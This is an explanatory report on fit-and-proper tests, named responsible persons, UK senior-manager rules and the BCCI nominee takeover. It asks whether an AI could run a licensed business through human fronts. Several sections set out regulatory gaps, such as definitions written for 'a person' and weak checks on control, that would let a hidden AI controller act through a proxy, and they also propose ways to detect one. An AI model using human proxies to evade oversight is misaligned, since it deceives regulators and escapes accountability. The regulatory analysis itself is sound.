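# Fit-and-proper tests and named responsible persons: can an AI hold a licence through human fronts?

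## What licensing rules require of named people

A fit-and-proper test is a regulator's assessment of whether a person is honest, competent and financially sound enough to hold a role in a licensed business or own a stake in one. In *Fit and Proper*, a short definition from the International Association of Deposit Insurers (IADI), fitness means competence, which authorities judge from qualifications, experience and track record, and propriety means integrity.

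Governments use fit-and-proper tests in trades where customers cannot easily judge the operator and a dishonest operator could do serious damage. Banks hold other people's savings. Money service businesses, such as currency exchanges and firms that send money abroad, can move criminal cash across borders along with other customers' money. Criminals also value a licence because it makes them look respectable. HMRC, the United Kingdom's tax authority, supervises many businesses' compliance with money laundering rules. Its annual assessment (HMRC, 2021) reported that in 2014 it found growing numbers of criminals trying to register as high value dealers (traders who take large payments in cash) to appear legitimate. HMRC began to examine every such application more closely. Between 2014–15 and 2019–20, only 27% of applications ended in registration, though some of the others came from honest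 traders who had misread the definition of a high value dealer.

Most licences of this kind go to companies, which are hard to hold to account. A new company has no history to inspect, nobody can imprison it, and its owners can dissolve it and form another. Regulators therefore require named responsible persons, identified humans whom a licence or registration makes answerable for a business or activity.

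### Who has to be named

The closest thing to a global standard for banks is a set of 29 principles from the Basel Committee, an international body of banking supervisors. The committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* describes them as the de facto minimum for sound supervision. Principle 5, set out in *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024), covers licensing. The licensing authority must assess the proposed board members and senior managers. It must also identify the major shareholders, including the beneficial owners (the humans who ultimately own or control a company, whoever is named on paper), and judge whether they are suitable. The same duty extends to "others that may exert significant influence", which on its face would include someone with no post and no shares.

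The European Union's rules are more detailed. Its securities and banking authorities, ESMA and EBA (2026), set them out in draft guidelines on suitability, the EU's word for much the same test. National authorities assess every member of a bank's management body and, in large institutions, the chief financial officer and the heads of the internal control functions. A branch of a non-EU bank needs at least two people in the member state who effectively direct its business. (British banking has a further regime, in which individual senior managers answer personally for their own areas.)

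Money service businesses in the UK are much smaller, and their rules are easier to follow. Under HMRC's public guidance, *The fit and proper test*, the "beneficial owners, officers and managers" of the business must pass. They include directors, the company secretary, the managers who run or monitor the anti-money-laundering policies, and the nominated officer, who receives staff suspicions of money laundering and decides whether to report them. Owners count if they hold more than 25% of the business, according to *HMRC Fit and Proper Test*, a guide by the accountancy firm My Tax Accountant.

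HMRC also includes anybody who is "effectively directing" the business without a director's title, and defines that by what the person does. Somebody who makes financial decisions for the firm, signs on its bank account, decides how much credit customers get, or hires and dismisses staff may qualify. This is sensible because a person who wants to stay hidden will not take the title, but it relies on the applicant to identify these people.

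### The assessment, step by step

HMRC gives the example of an owner who employs a director to manage a money service business, employs another manager to recruit staff, and works through ten agents. The owner and the director must both take the fit and proper test. The recruitment manager may not have to, unless the job includes vetting the agents. The business must satisfy itself that the agents would pass and keep records to prove it, but the agents do not apply to HMRC themselves.

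The business applies online, answers a questionnaire and pays a fee for each person. A pass holds for that business only, because risks differ between businesses, according to *ECSH44625*, a page of HMRC's internal Economic Crime Supervision Handbook. EU banks submit more documents. *Consultation Papers on the suitability package* (Bouzemarene and Steinbach-Shmeljov, 2026), a set of slides for an EBA hearing, lists a questionnaire, a CV and the bank's own internal assessment of the candidate. Together, these must cover skills, reputation, honesty, independence of mind and the time the person can give.

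According to HMRC's *ECSH45780*, an administrative officer checks the fee, examines foreign nationals' identity documents by hand, and compares the application with the firm's website and with Companies House, the UK company register, to see whether it omits anybody.

Under the procedure in HMRC's *ECSH44383*, the official deciding the case asks HMRC's intelligence service for a criminal record check. Anyone with an unspent conviction for an offence listed in the regulations automatically fails the test. (A conviction becomes "spent" when the law stops counting it after a set time.) The official then looks for persistent breaches of the money-laundering rules and for signs that somebody might use the business to launder money. ESMA and EBA warn banks that the absence of convictions may not be enough to dismiss an allegation of wrongdoing.

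**References and experience.** Former employers and other regulators can confirm the claims in a CV. HMRC checks what applicants write against records from other authorities, commercial organisations and law enforcement. ESMA and EBA likewise have national authorities use the bank's documents and information from fellow authorities.

**Finances and source of funds.** HMRC considers each person's financial soundness, including their tax affairs. Its staff search Equifax (a credit reference agency), payroll tax records and a company database, among other systems. For banks, the Basel Committee says the authority must also assess where the initial capital came from and whether the shareholders could supply more if the bank got into trouble. The source of money is often harder to disguise than a job title, so checking it is one of the few early steps that can point to someone not named on the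 form.

**Interview.** HMRC interviews people only if its staff have questions, either by telephone or at one of its offices. Interviews play a larger role in euro-area banking, and the European Central Bank's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) has a chapter on them.

HMRC must refuse to register a business if any owner, officer or manager fails the test. It has 45 days to decide, or longer if it asks for more information, and it refuses applicants who do not reply within 21 days. It met the 45-day limit in only 72% of cases in 2019–20 and in 86% in December 2020. Large EU banks wait longer. The draft EU guidelines allow four months for a decision, with a possible two-month extension (Huertas, Wilkowski and Baumann, *EBA and ESMA consultation on revised joint Guidelines on the suitability assessment*). ESMA and EBA also tell authorities to reject a candidate if the bank has not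 sent enough information to prove that the person is suitable.

HMRC refused 1.7% of applications in 2019–20, across all the trades it registers. The rate could be this low because the test deters bad applicants from applying or because it lets them through.

**Continuing duties.** A licensed business must keep the regulator informed. Under the ECB's *Fit and proper* (2026), banks must immediately report any new fact that may materially affect a person's suitability, such as a criminal investigation or a conflict of interest. ESMA and EBA want significant banks to reassess their board members at least once a year and other banks to do so at least every two years.

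The British rules for newcomers to a money service business leave a gap. HMRC's public guidance gives a new owner or manager 30 days after the change to apply for the fit-and-proper test, or 14 if the person is the nominated officer or is responsible for compliance. Yet HMRC tells its staff in *ECSH51300* that new appointees must pass before they start the role. Both rules can hold only if the appointee does not act in the role until they pass. HMRC also acknowledges in *ECSH41035* that sometimes all the named people change after approval, so a business can be registered although nobody in it has passed.

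### A real person, a suitable person, a person in control

The steps above combine three requirements, each of which needs different evidence. There must be a real human behind the name. That person must pass the checks on character, competence and finances. The same person must also actually control the business or do the job named on the form.

An identity check establishes that a named person exists and is who they claim to be, and a control check establishes that the person really directs or owns the business. The check of character and competence comes between the two and depends heavily on the identity check, because a criminal records search is worthless if the officer searches under the wrong name.

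Existence and suitability are much easier to verify than control, mostly because other people have already recorded the evidence. Passport offices, courts, tax authorities and credit agencies made their records for their own purposes, usually years before the application and with no interest in its outcome. An officer at a desk can compare them in an afternoon. Forgery and stolen identities are real problems, but a forger's documents have to match records that somebody else keeps.

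A person's control of a business leaves no such trail. It can change overnight, and most of the evidence for it (minutes, contracts, emails, bank mandates) comes from the business under examination. A new company lacks even that evidence, because nobody has yet taken a decision that the regulator could trace. The regulator is also trying to prove a negative, that nobody else is giving the instructions. The most useful front is a real person with a clean record and relevant experience, who passes the identity and character checks honestly and so makes a false claim about who is in charge more credible.

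Under HMRC's *ECSH45792*, staff check Companies House and the firm's website for owners, officers and managers missing from its application, and give the firm 21 days to add them. This will catch a careless applicant, or a controller hidden only from HMRC, but it cannot find a person named in none of the three places. Company Record's *Shadow Directors and the People the Register Doesn't Name*, a post on a company-data site, criticises Companies House for a similar gap, because its newer identity verification covers formally appointed directors but misses people who act as directors, or instruct them, without an appointment. The post is a weak source, but its reasoning applies to any register that verifies only the names it receives.

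Regulators have ways to test who controls a business. ESMA and EBA direct banks, when they reassess a board, to consider how often directors attend, how actively they take part, and whether one person or a small group dominates decisions. Minutes and job descriptions help to establish who was responsible for what. HMRC officers may, on reasonable grounds, enter premises, watch the business at work and interview those who run it. They need such powers because disqualified directors may still be active in a business. HMRC's *ECSH34215* warns staff of this and lists evidence that would show it.

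These checks take time and need something to prompt them, and most can happen only after the licence is issued. In 2019–20 HMRC carried out 817 face-to-face and 1,012 desk-based interventions while supervising more than 30,000 businesses. That is about six interventions for every hundred businesses, and some businesses received several. Every applicant in the trades subject to the test goes through the record searches, but only a small minority get a serious check of who controls them.

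### Nominees and straw men

A nominee holds a post or shares on another's behalf. Many countries allow this if the parties disclose it, and using a nominee is not in itself a sign of fraud. A custodian bank, for example, may hold shares for thousands of investors whose names never appear on the company's register. The Basel Committee assumes such holdings exist, and its Principle 6 requires supervisors to obtain the identities of the beneficial owners behind shares held by nominees and custodians, and behind any vehicle that might disguise ownership.

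A straw man is a nominee used to hide who is really in control. The person behind the straw man is a hidden controller, meaning someone who directs a licensed business without being named to the regulator. The share certificate and the contract between the two may look exactly like those of a lawful nominee. The difference is that the regulator knows whom a lawful nominee acts for and can test that person too, whereas with a straw man it tests only the nominee, who is not in control.

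In 2013 HMRC refused to register a British company that offered virtual offices, because its sole shareholder, a Mr Hunt, had been convicted of conspiracy to defraud and sentenced to eight years in prison. His appeal is on BAILII (2014), a public database of court decisions. Hunt transferred his shares to his wife, though he also asked HMRC to review the refusal. The transfer may have been genuine, but it put a new and presumably clean name on the share register, and HMRC would then have searched her record. Only a check on who controlled the company could have told HMRC whether its owner had really changed.

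Regulators have broad powers against straw men, but these are of little use until somebody discovers the arrangement. A licensing authority that follows the Basel principles can revoke a licence it granted on false information, and a supervisor can reverse a change of ownership. HMRC warns individuals that they may face prosecution if they give false or misleading answers.

### Why an AI cannot take the post itself

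An AI system cannot be one of the named people. Company law often rules this out before any licensing rule applies. Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, where *§ 141. Board of directors* of the Delaware Code requires a board to have one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". A natural person is a human being, so neither a company nor a computer program can sit on the board, however competent it is.

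A licensing authority would hardly need the statute to reject an AI as a named person. An AI has no passport or tax history and cannot have a criminal record, so the assessment would stop at the identity check. It also cannot go to prison, which removes much of the purpose of naming a responsible person.

Elani Vogel, a forensics manager, argues in IT-Online's *AI in the boardroom* (2026) that South African directors are not allowed to keep their seats and hand their decisions to an AI. She cites academic work that reads the Companies Act as letting directors delegate their duties only to a human or a legal entity, and an AI is neither. A South African court held in 1980 that directors may rely on information from others but must apply their own judgement to it. That case long predates the technology, and a company-law researcher writing in allAfrica's *AI Has Arrived in South Africa's Boardrooms*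 finds that current law gives boards little guidance on AI, although directors stay accountable for what the board decides. Vogel's reading is therefore plausible but not settled law.

Some American legislators want to block a different route, in which an AI would itself become a legal person. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) covers one such bill and names five other states that have passed or considered similar measures. The Oklahoma sponsor worries that companies would blame the AI and escape liability. Other proposals would instead allow companies that software runs without a board. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) describes a draft Delaware bill to do this, and Mint's *Javier Milei's proposal of an AI-run company with no humans involved* criticises a similar plan by Argentina's president.

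The existing rules control who holds the post much more than where the holder's decisions come from. Delaware lets a corporation's business go on "by or under the direction of" its board, so directors need not do the work themselves, and it protects those who rely in good faith on officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. The statute describes an expert as a "person", so it is doubtful whether the same protection covers a director who relies on software. But doubt about a defence in a later lawsuit does little to stop a director from signing whatever the software produces. HMRC's definition of effective direction has a related weakness. It lists what "a person" does, so it may not cover an AI that set customers' credit limits and told staff how to do their jobs, even though the AI would be doing several things on the list.

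The human involved with such a system could be a principal or a proxy. A human principal is someone on whose behalf the AI acts and who can direct it and answer for it. A licensed money-transfer firm whose owner uses AI to screen payments has a human principal, and the people it names can genuinely hold their roles. A human proxy fills a required role while the AI makes the decisions, whether or not the human knows it. The two can be hard to tell apart. The Business Times' *Will companies ever be run by an AI CEO?* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, could see himself remaining the public face of an otherwise largely automated company. Whether he would then be a principal or a proxy depends on whether he could still overrule the system and did so in practice, which a regulator would find no easier to establish than any other fact about control.

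An AI trying to run a licensed business with no human principal would therefore need human proxies. Would it have to recruit them openly, or deceive them about what they were signing? Would a regulator that had checked the proxies' passports, records and bank accounts notice that someone or something else was making the decisions?

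## British banking: senior managers who answer personally

British banks are among the hardest places to install a human front. A bank's senior manager must pass a fit-and-proper test and then answers personally for a defined part of the business. If that part goes badly wrong, the regulator knows whom to question and can fine the manager or ban them from the industry. One offence carries a prison sentence. Anyone who lends their name to a hidden controller therefore takes a serious risk.

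Two regulators run the Senior Managers and Certification Regime: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and insurers. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government introduced the regime in 2016, after the financial crisis had damaged confidence in regulators. It started with banks and now covers most authorised financial firms. National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) describes its three parts. Senior managers need a regulator's approval before they start. Firms must certify every year that staff in other roles that could cause harm are fit and proper. Basic conduct rules apply to almost everyone at a firm.

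### What a senior manager takes on

A bank must assess a candidate for senior manager itself and get the regulator's approval before making the appointment. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 defines a senior management function by what the holder does. The function involves managing part of a firm's affairs where mistakes could have serious consequences, and taking part in decisions counts as managing. A human who secretly made an approved manager's decisions would therefore probably be performing a senior management function without approval.

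The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business the candidate will answer for. Banks also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together. Large banks make many decisions in committee, so without the statement each member could blame the others after a failure. But the person who must answer for an area may not be the one who makes its decisions.

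The duty of responsibility gives the statement its force. Under the 2000 Act, a regulator can act against a senior manager if it proves that the firm broke a regulatory requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position to prevent or stop the breach. An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulators in 2016.

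There is no complete list of reasonable steps. Much depends on what the manager knew or should have known, what information they asked for, and how they reacted to warnings. Managers may delegate, but the conduct rules require them to take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and to oversee the work effectively. For example, a chief risk officer can have others build the bank's risk models but must know enough to notice when the models are failing.

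The criminal offence is much narrower. Section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 applies to a senior manager who takes or agrees to a decision that causes a bank to fail, or who does not take available steps to prevent that decision. The prosecution must show that the manager knew the decision might cause the bank to fail, and that their conduct fell far below what one could reasonably expect of someone in the role. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

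Agreeing to the decision is enough, so a manager could not escape by showing that an AI had proposed it. But the prosecution must also prove that the manager knew about the danger, and a manager who approved an AI's proposals without reading them might not have known. Not reading the proposals could therefore help the manager in a criminal court, although it would count against the manager under the duty of responsibility.

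### Approval times and refusal rates

The law gives the regulators three months to decide on a senior manager's application, and they rarely take that long. When the FCA announced the first reforms of the regime in 2026, it reported that the PRA had decided every application in its latest quarter within three months and 98% within two. The FCA's median decision time was 38 days in April to June 2025, according to Financial Institutions News (2025). The government wants to shorten the limit to two months, and both regulators already voluntarily report their performance against that target.

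These figures measure speed. The FCA's summary of its 2025/26 performance covers 50 metrics, many of them about timeliness, but omits how many senior managers the FCA approved or refused and how many withdrew. Even a full count would need careful reading. A PRA performance report, copied on regalert.today, defines a closed case as one that ends in a decision or in the firm's voluntary withdrawal, and treats a later resubmission as a separate case. If a bank withdraws a weak candidate after a poor interview and returns with a better one who is approved, the count therefore rises by two closed cases and no refusals.

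We also can't infer much from a low refusal rate about how accurately the regulator judges applicants. If a share *p* of applicants is unsuitable, and the regulator catches a share *d* of those and wrongly refuses a share *f* of the suitable ones, the refusal rate is *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*. We can't work out all three unknowns from that rate alone. Even with no wrongful refusals, a 1% refusal rate could mean that 1% of applicants were unsuitable and the regulator caught them all, or that 10% were unsuitable and it caught one in ten. In the second case, the regulator would approve 90 unsuitable people for senior posts in every thousand applications.

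The FCA's figures for cryptoasset firms, which cover businesses rather than individual managers, show how hard it is to interpret a change in the rate. City AM's *Cryptoasset approvals surge as FCA softens stance* reports that refusals fell from nine to one in the year to April 2026, while applications fell from 27 to 22. City AM takes this as a sign of a softer regulator, but also suggests that earlier refusals may have deterred later applicants. The FCA approved 13 firms that year, so by the end of the year it had neither approved nor refused at least eight of the 22 applications.

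A better measure would be the number of approved managers who prove unsuitable within several years of approval, though it would still miss fronts who were never exposed.

### Where the checks worked and where they failed

The checks work best when an applicant has a past record that the regulator can find. In 2004 Samson Sonibare, the sole director and shareholder of Prominence Technology, asked the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), to approve him for all five posts that his mortgage and insurance business had to fill. The form asked for his financial services work since the start of 1994. He left out Maiden Investments, a company he had run that, without authorisation, offered investors a supposedly guaranteed 10% return. Two Russian embassy staff in Addis Ababa had complained about delays in getting their money back, and a government department had investigated.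 The FSA discovered his role at Maiden through its normal enquiries. When officials asked about it, he replied that the company had only marketed books.

The FSA refused both Sonibare and his business, Prominence Technology. The Financial Services and Markets Tribunal upheld the refusal in *Prominence Technology Limited v The Financial Services Authority* (2005) and called his claim that Maiden had done no investment business a deliberate untruth. It didn't accept every point against him, and excused him for not mentioning a Bank of England warning over a book he had written on setting up private banks. Sonibare stressed that he had no convictions, so a criminal record check alone would have cleared him. The case against him came from the history of another company and the work of investigators in a different department.

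The FSA also told the tribunal that it would consider a new application from Prominence with somebody else in the posts on its merits, but would treat Sonibare's continuing relationship with the company as relevant. The FSA knew to look for him behind a replacement only because he had first applied in his own name.

The FCA made a similar comparison of records after EAK Group, a used-car dealer, applied in 2023 for permission to arrange customer finance. The application listed one director, but the caseworker found three at Companies House. The listed director explained that he had named only himself because he would run the business, while his co-owner was a student with limited involvement. He said the third director had already left. He then fell out with the FCA over a telephone call and stopped supplying information, which led it to refuse the application. In *EAK Group Ltd v The Financial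 Conduct Authority* (2025), the Upper Tribunal upheld the refusal, though it found him a candid witness. The search had revealed an omission, but there was no finding that anyone was using him as a front.

Paul Flowers's approval went wrong for a different reason. The FSA approved Flowers, a Methodist minister, as chairman of the Co-operative Bank in 2010. His identity was clear, and it was known that he had not had a career in banking. In 2013 the bank disclosed a £1.5 billion hole in its capital and he stepped down. That November the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked him for the bank's total assets. He said £3 billion, but the true figure was about £47 billion.

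The FSA had misjudged his competence, which also matters for control. A chairman who does not know the size of the bank has to depend on whoever briefs him, and cannot tell whether the briefing is any good. A hard test of competence is therefore also a partial test of control, because people who don't understand a business can hardly direct it. It is only partial because a highly competent person may still agree to take instructions.

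The FCA's *Final Notice* (2018) on David Mullins describes a case closer to the problem of fronts. Mullins was a director of Secure My Money, an online credit broker. In late 2013 he and his colleagues let a shareholder, Mark Kennedy, run his own loan-broking website, The1Loan, under the firm's licence. Secure My Money collected the customers' fees and passed more than £3.3 million to Kennedy's company in less than seven months. It told the FCA that The1Loan was one of its own trading names. Kennedy agreed to pay each director £10,000 a month for continued use of the firm's payment account, but never did.

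Kennedy held shares in Secure My Money and was briefly its sole director, so his name was not missing. The directors concealed that he owned The1Loan, which comparing names with Companies House would not have revealed. Customers who did not know about Kennedy's role exposed the firm by complaining about unexpected fees. The Financial Ombudsman Service received 656 complaints between January and late May 2014, and the FCA contacted the firm that May. One director sent screenshots of two websites, left out The1Loan, and said the sites would close to new customers, but the firm went on taking new customers' money. The FCA's notice relies heavily on internal emails and payment records, which show who kept the proceeds. The FCA banned Mullins in July 2018, four years after the firm went into liquidation.

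Mullins's case does not show how well prior approval works. Secure My Money had a licence from an older regulator and then an interim permission from the FCA. When the FCA banned Mullins, it applied its guidance for people who were not approved persons. Prior approval might not have helped much anyway, because Mullins and his fellow directors were real people who actually ran a brokerage before they let Kennedy use its licence.

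### A lighter gate from 2027

The government and the regulators want to halve the administrative burden of the regime. The Treasury and both regulators consulted in July 2025, and most of the first changes took effect on 24 April 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). One of these changes makes a criminal record check valid for six months instead of three (FCA, 2026).

According to Linklaters, the larger changes depend on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which would also bring in the two-month limit. The regulators published their proposals for using the new powers on 22 October 2026. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) lists the roles that would no longer need approval: the chairs of the board's risk, audit, remuneration and nomination committees, the senior independent director and the head of internal audit. The employing firm would assess these people itself and notify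 the regulator, and they would still have the same duties as other senior managers. Someone could cover for an absent senior manager without approval for 18 weeks, up from 12.

The proposals would end annual certification of staff below senior managers. They would also end the requirement to keep sending the FCA updated statements of responsibilities, as Lewis Silkin explains in *SM&CR Overhaul Gathers Pace* (2026). In *FCA SMCR Review* (2026), Travers Smith expects the final rules to be published in the first half of 2027 and the changes to start about six months later.

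Most of the proposals would make little difference to who controls a bank, but the choice of roles to exempt from the regulator's prior approval is worrying. A head of internal audit or a senior independent director is well placed to notice if a chief executive only signs what somebody else has decided, and the bank would choose and vet these people itself. A minority of respondents to the Treasury's consultation warned that firms might appoint unsuitable people under internal pressure, for example from a group's headquarters, and that regulators would see less of the turnover in senior posts.

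HM Treasury replied that regulators could still intervene after an appointment, and it intends to let them require prior approval at particular firms. The FCA accepts that its own proposals could introduce risk, according to Macfarlanes' *SMCR Reform* (2026), and has asked whether it should keep parts of the certification system. The loss of prior approval may be modest, because it was never very good at finding hidden controllers. But it lets the regulator interview an independent insider before that person owes their job to the people they are supposed to watch.

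### Who answers when a bank relies on AI

Most British financial firms used AI by late 2026, with a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England putting the share at 86%, as The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports. In January the Treasury Committee had asked the FCA for guidance on AI, including the assurance it expects from senior managers about harm that AI might cause. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that the FCA promised in March to share examples of good and poor practice. The FCA published them on 19 October in *AI in financial services* (2026), with 20 short case studies.

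The FCA created no new rules for AI because it thinks the existing ones already cover it. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, it expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce the AI risks in their own areas, and to get expert help where they need it. Human oversight should be meaningful rather than box-ticking. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees a model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for its use. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) says the FCA will not let firms outsource responsibility to algorithms or technology vendors.

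In November the FCA and three other regulators, writing to ministers through their joint forum, asked companies to identify and meet the legal requirements before launching AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The FCA then published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) picks out two points from the FCA's statement. Whether a business needs authorisation depends on what its agent does, so a budgeting assistant that begins to arrange loans may bring its provider under the rules. A regulated firm also remains responsible for its own obligations when it relies on somebody else's agent. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) adds that these obligations stay with the firm's senior managers as well as the firm itself.

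David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October examples shed little light on what the FCA expects. He seems to be right about oversight. A human will clearly take the blame, but "meaningful" oversight could mean anything from a careful review of every decision to a monthly look at a dashboard. The FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework for agents that covers identity, delegated authority and accountability, which may produce a more exact standard.

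### A manager who only endorses the AI's decisions

If an AI sets a bank's lending limits and the chief risk officer, a real person who is qualified and approved, signs each one without reading it, does she breach the regime?

British rules set no minimum share of decisions that a manager must originate, and a manager with a good system may sensibly accept nearly all its recommendations. But the conduct rules require her to take reasonable steps to control her area effectively, and she is hardly doing so if she signs the recommendations without reading them. She could be in breach even if the bank has lost no money and broken no other rule. The duty of responsibility would apply only once the bank itself had broken a requirement in her area.

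She might argue that she has delegated the work, but the conduct rule on delegation refers to an appropriate "person", which an AI is not, so it arguably doesn't cover her arrangement. In that case she has delegated nothing and the decisions remain her own, which makes signing them unread even harder to defend. This reading also fits the FCA's 2026 statements better.

The law is probably weaker on the AI itself. If a disqualified banker secretly set the limits, he would be performing a senior manager's function without approval, and the regulators could act against him and the bank on that ground alone. An AI in his place would probably not trigger the approval rules, because they, like HMRC's definition of effective direction, concern what people do. The regulators would instead have to show that the chief risk officer's oversight was inadequate, which is a matter of degree and takes much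 longer to prove. Their case might be simpler if she had described a role in her application that she never meant to perform, because the Prominence decision shows how heavily a tribunal can weigh a lack of candour, but it would be difficult to prove what she intended at the time.

A supervisor who suspected her could begin by interviewing her and asking her to explain particular limits. This would expose a manager like Flowers. It would work less well on a manager the AI had briefed, so the supervisor should choose which decisions to ask about during the interview and ask what would have changed her mind.

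The system's logs are harder to rehearse for. If they show that she approved 300 complex limits in ten minutes, she did not read them. They would also show how often she rejected or altered a recommendation, but that figure has the same flaw as a regulator's refusal rate, because a manager who accepts 99% may have an excellent system or may not be checking its recommendations. The bank could find out which by mixing recommendations with known mistakes among real ones in a test environment, where they could do no harm, and counting how many she caught.

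The supervisor should also find out whether she can switch the system off, change its instructions or run the department without it for a week. If she has never had the access or the staff to do any of this, she is a human proxy, even if she sincerely believes that she is in charge.

All of this requires records. The FCA found that some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve their uses of AI, which left gaps in the documents an auditor would need, National Law Review reports. Legal 500 advises businesses to agree with their AI suppliers on access to records of the user's instructions, the agent's actions and the controls in place. Once the manager had been in the job for a while, a supervisor could use the same records to see who was really making the decisions.

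## BCCI and First American: nominee shareholders in a US bank takeover

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) secretly controlled the biggest bank in Washington, DC, for most of the 1980s. It did so through real, mostly rich shareholders, including the rulers of two Gulf emirates. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, decides who may take over a company that owns banks. It suspected BCCI's involvement from the beginning and asked the shareholders about it directly. They denied being fronts, their lawyers supported the denial, and the Fed approved the takeover in August 1981. The Fed did not see good evidence against them until December 1990.

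Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded BCCI in 1972 and ran it mostly from London. Its holding company and one of its two main banks were in Luxembourg, and the other main bank was in the Cayman Islands, so no single authority supervised the whole group. BCCI used this structure to hide billions of dollars in fraudulent transactions, according to *The Federal Reserve's Views on BCCI*, which Fed officials Corrigan, Mattingly and Taylor presented to Congress in September 1991.

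BCCI first tried to enter the United States in the mid-1970s, when a young Pakistani applied to buy a small New York bank. He reported an income of about $34,000 a year and assets of $4.5 million, of which $3 million was a loan from his sister. John Heimann, the state's banking superintendent, noticed that he had no banking experience and planned to rely on BCCI for advice. Heimann looked into BCCI, found that it had no main regulator and no consolidated accounts, and put the application on hold. BCCI failed again with a different nominee and bank, then turned to much richer nominees. *BCCI in the United States*, a chapter of the 1992 Senate report by John Kerry and Hank Brown, describes the first two attempts.

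### Four buyers with just under 5% each

In late 1977 BCCI turned its attention to Financial General Bankshares, a Washington company that owned banks in several states. BCCI had good reason to hide its involvement, because Bank of America owned about a quarter of it, which made it illegal for BCCI to buy a bank outside California. BCCI also did not believe it could meet the Fed's requirements.

Between December 1977 and February 1978, BCCI's agents bought almost 20% of Financial General in the names of four clients. They were Kamal Adham, a former head of Saudi intelligence; Faisal al-Fulaij, a Kuwaiti businessman; and two sons of the ruler of Abu Dhabi, one of them a minor. Each client held slightly less than 5%, the level above which American securities law requires a person or group to disclose a stake in a listed company.

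Abdus Sami, a BCCI officer, explained the plan to Abedi in a telex on 30 January 1978, which the Federal Reserve Board (1991) quoted in its charges. Sami had already given out the names of Adham and Fulaij, and he wrote, "We want two other names immediately." The group had bought 17.5% of the company by then, so BCCI was apparently looking for people to name as owners of shares its agents had already bought.

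The secrecy lasted about a week, until Bert Lance, President Carter's former budget director and now an adviser to BCCI, told a meeting of Financial General's shareholders that the group held 20% and wanted control. Financial General sued, and so did the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share trading. BCCI and its clients settled with the commission at once, without admitting anything. In the company's case, a federal judge found in April 1978 that the four clients had relied heavily, if not exclusively, on Abedi and BCCI. Two of them had given BCCI the power to vote their shares. BCCI's agents had also tried to buy many more shares than Abedi had buyers for. The judge ordered the group to undo its open-market purchases before it bought any more shares or made an offer for the company.

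A court had therefore described most of the features of a nominee arrangement three years before the Fed approved one.

### What the Fed asked and what it could check

The group set up a company called Credit and Commerce American Holdings (CCAH) to make the purchase. The Fed dismissed its first application in February 1979 because Maryland law did not allow a hostile takeover of a bank. Financial General's managers then ended their dispute with the group, and CCAH applied again in late 1980 with a list of 14 investors. CCAH's lawyers were Clark Clifford, a former Secretary of Defense, and his partner Robert Altman.

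According to the application, the investors would use their own money, and BCCI would not own shares, directly or indirectly, or lend anybody the money to buy them. Altman added in writing that none of the investors held shares as an "unidentified agent" for anyone else. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told the Fed that BCCI's absence was "critical" to its view of the application.

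To check all this, the Fed obtained financial statements from the investors' banks and accountants and asked the State Department, the Commerce Department and the CIA about the investors. None of the three agencies reported anything adverse. Some of the financial evidence was weak, such as a certificate in which an accountant estimated Adham's net worth at $134 million "without any responsibility", but the main investors undoubtedly had money.

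The nominees' wealth misled the Fed, which took their ability to pay for the shares themselves as support for their claim that they would. The young man in New York, by contrast, gave himself away because he plainly could not afford a bank. The checks covered identity and character but not control. A test of financial strength cannot distinguish a rich front from a rich investor, and neither has an embarrassing past for a background check to find.

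Sidney Bailey, Virginia's chief bank regulator, asked why the investors were offering so much for Financial General when the price bore little relation to its book value or its earlier share price. He suspected a hidden motive but could not say what it was. He also complained that he had only the applicants' word for their good intentions.

His objections led the Fed to hold an unusual hearing on 23 April 1981, where its lawyer Robert Mannion pressed the investors on how they had come together. Adham said a friend at the Saudi embassy had told him about Financial General, and he had then asked BCCI to analyse it. Fulaij said BCCI had suggested it to him. Both claimed they had not known the other was buying. When Mannion asked whether this was a coincidence, Fulaij nodded and Adham said such things happened in their part of the world. Mannion also asked why CCAH's name was so similar to BCCI's.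 Clifford replied that banks in the Gulf often used the words "credit" and "commerce".

Adham told the Fed that none of the investors would agree to be "a cover for somebody else". Asked what part BCCI would play, Clifford said: "None. There is no function of any kind on the part of BCCI."

The Fed approved the application on 25 August 1981. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), it relied largely on the background checks and on Clifford's assurances. Clifford was highly respected in Washington, and he had warned the hearing against prejudice towards Arab investors. Another of the group's lawyers, Baldwin Tuttle, had been Mannion's superior at the Fed, so to refuse the application, Mannion's colleagues would have had to decide that a former colleague's clients were lying.

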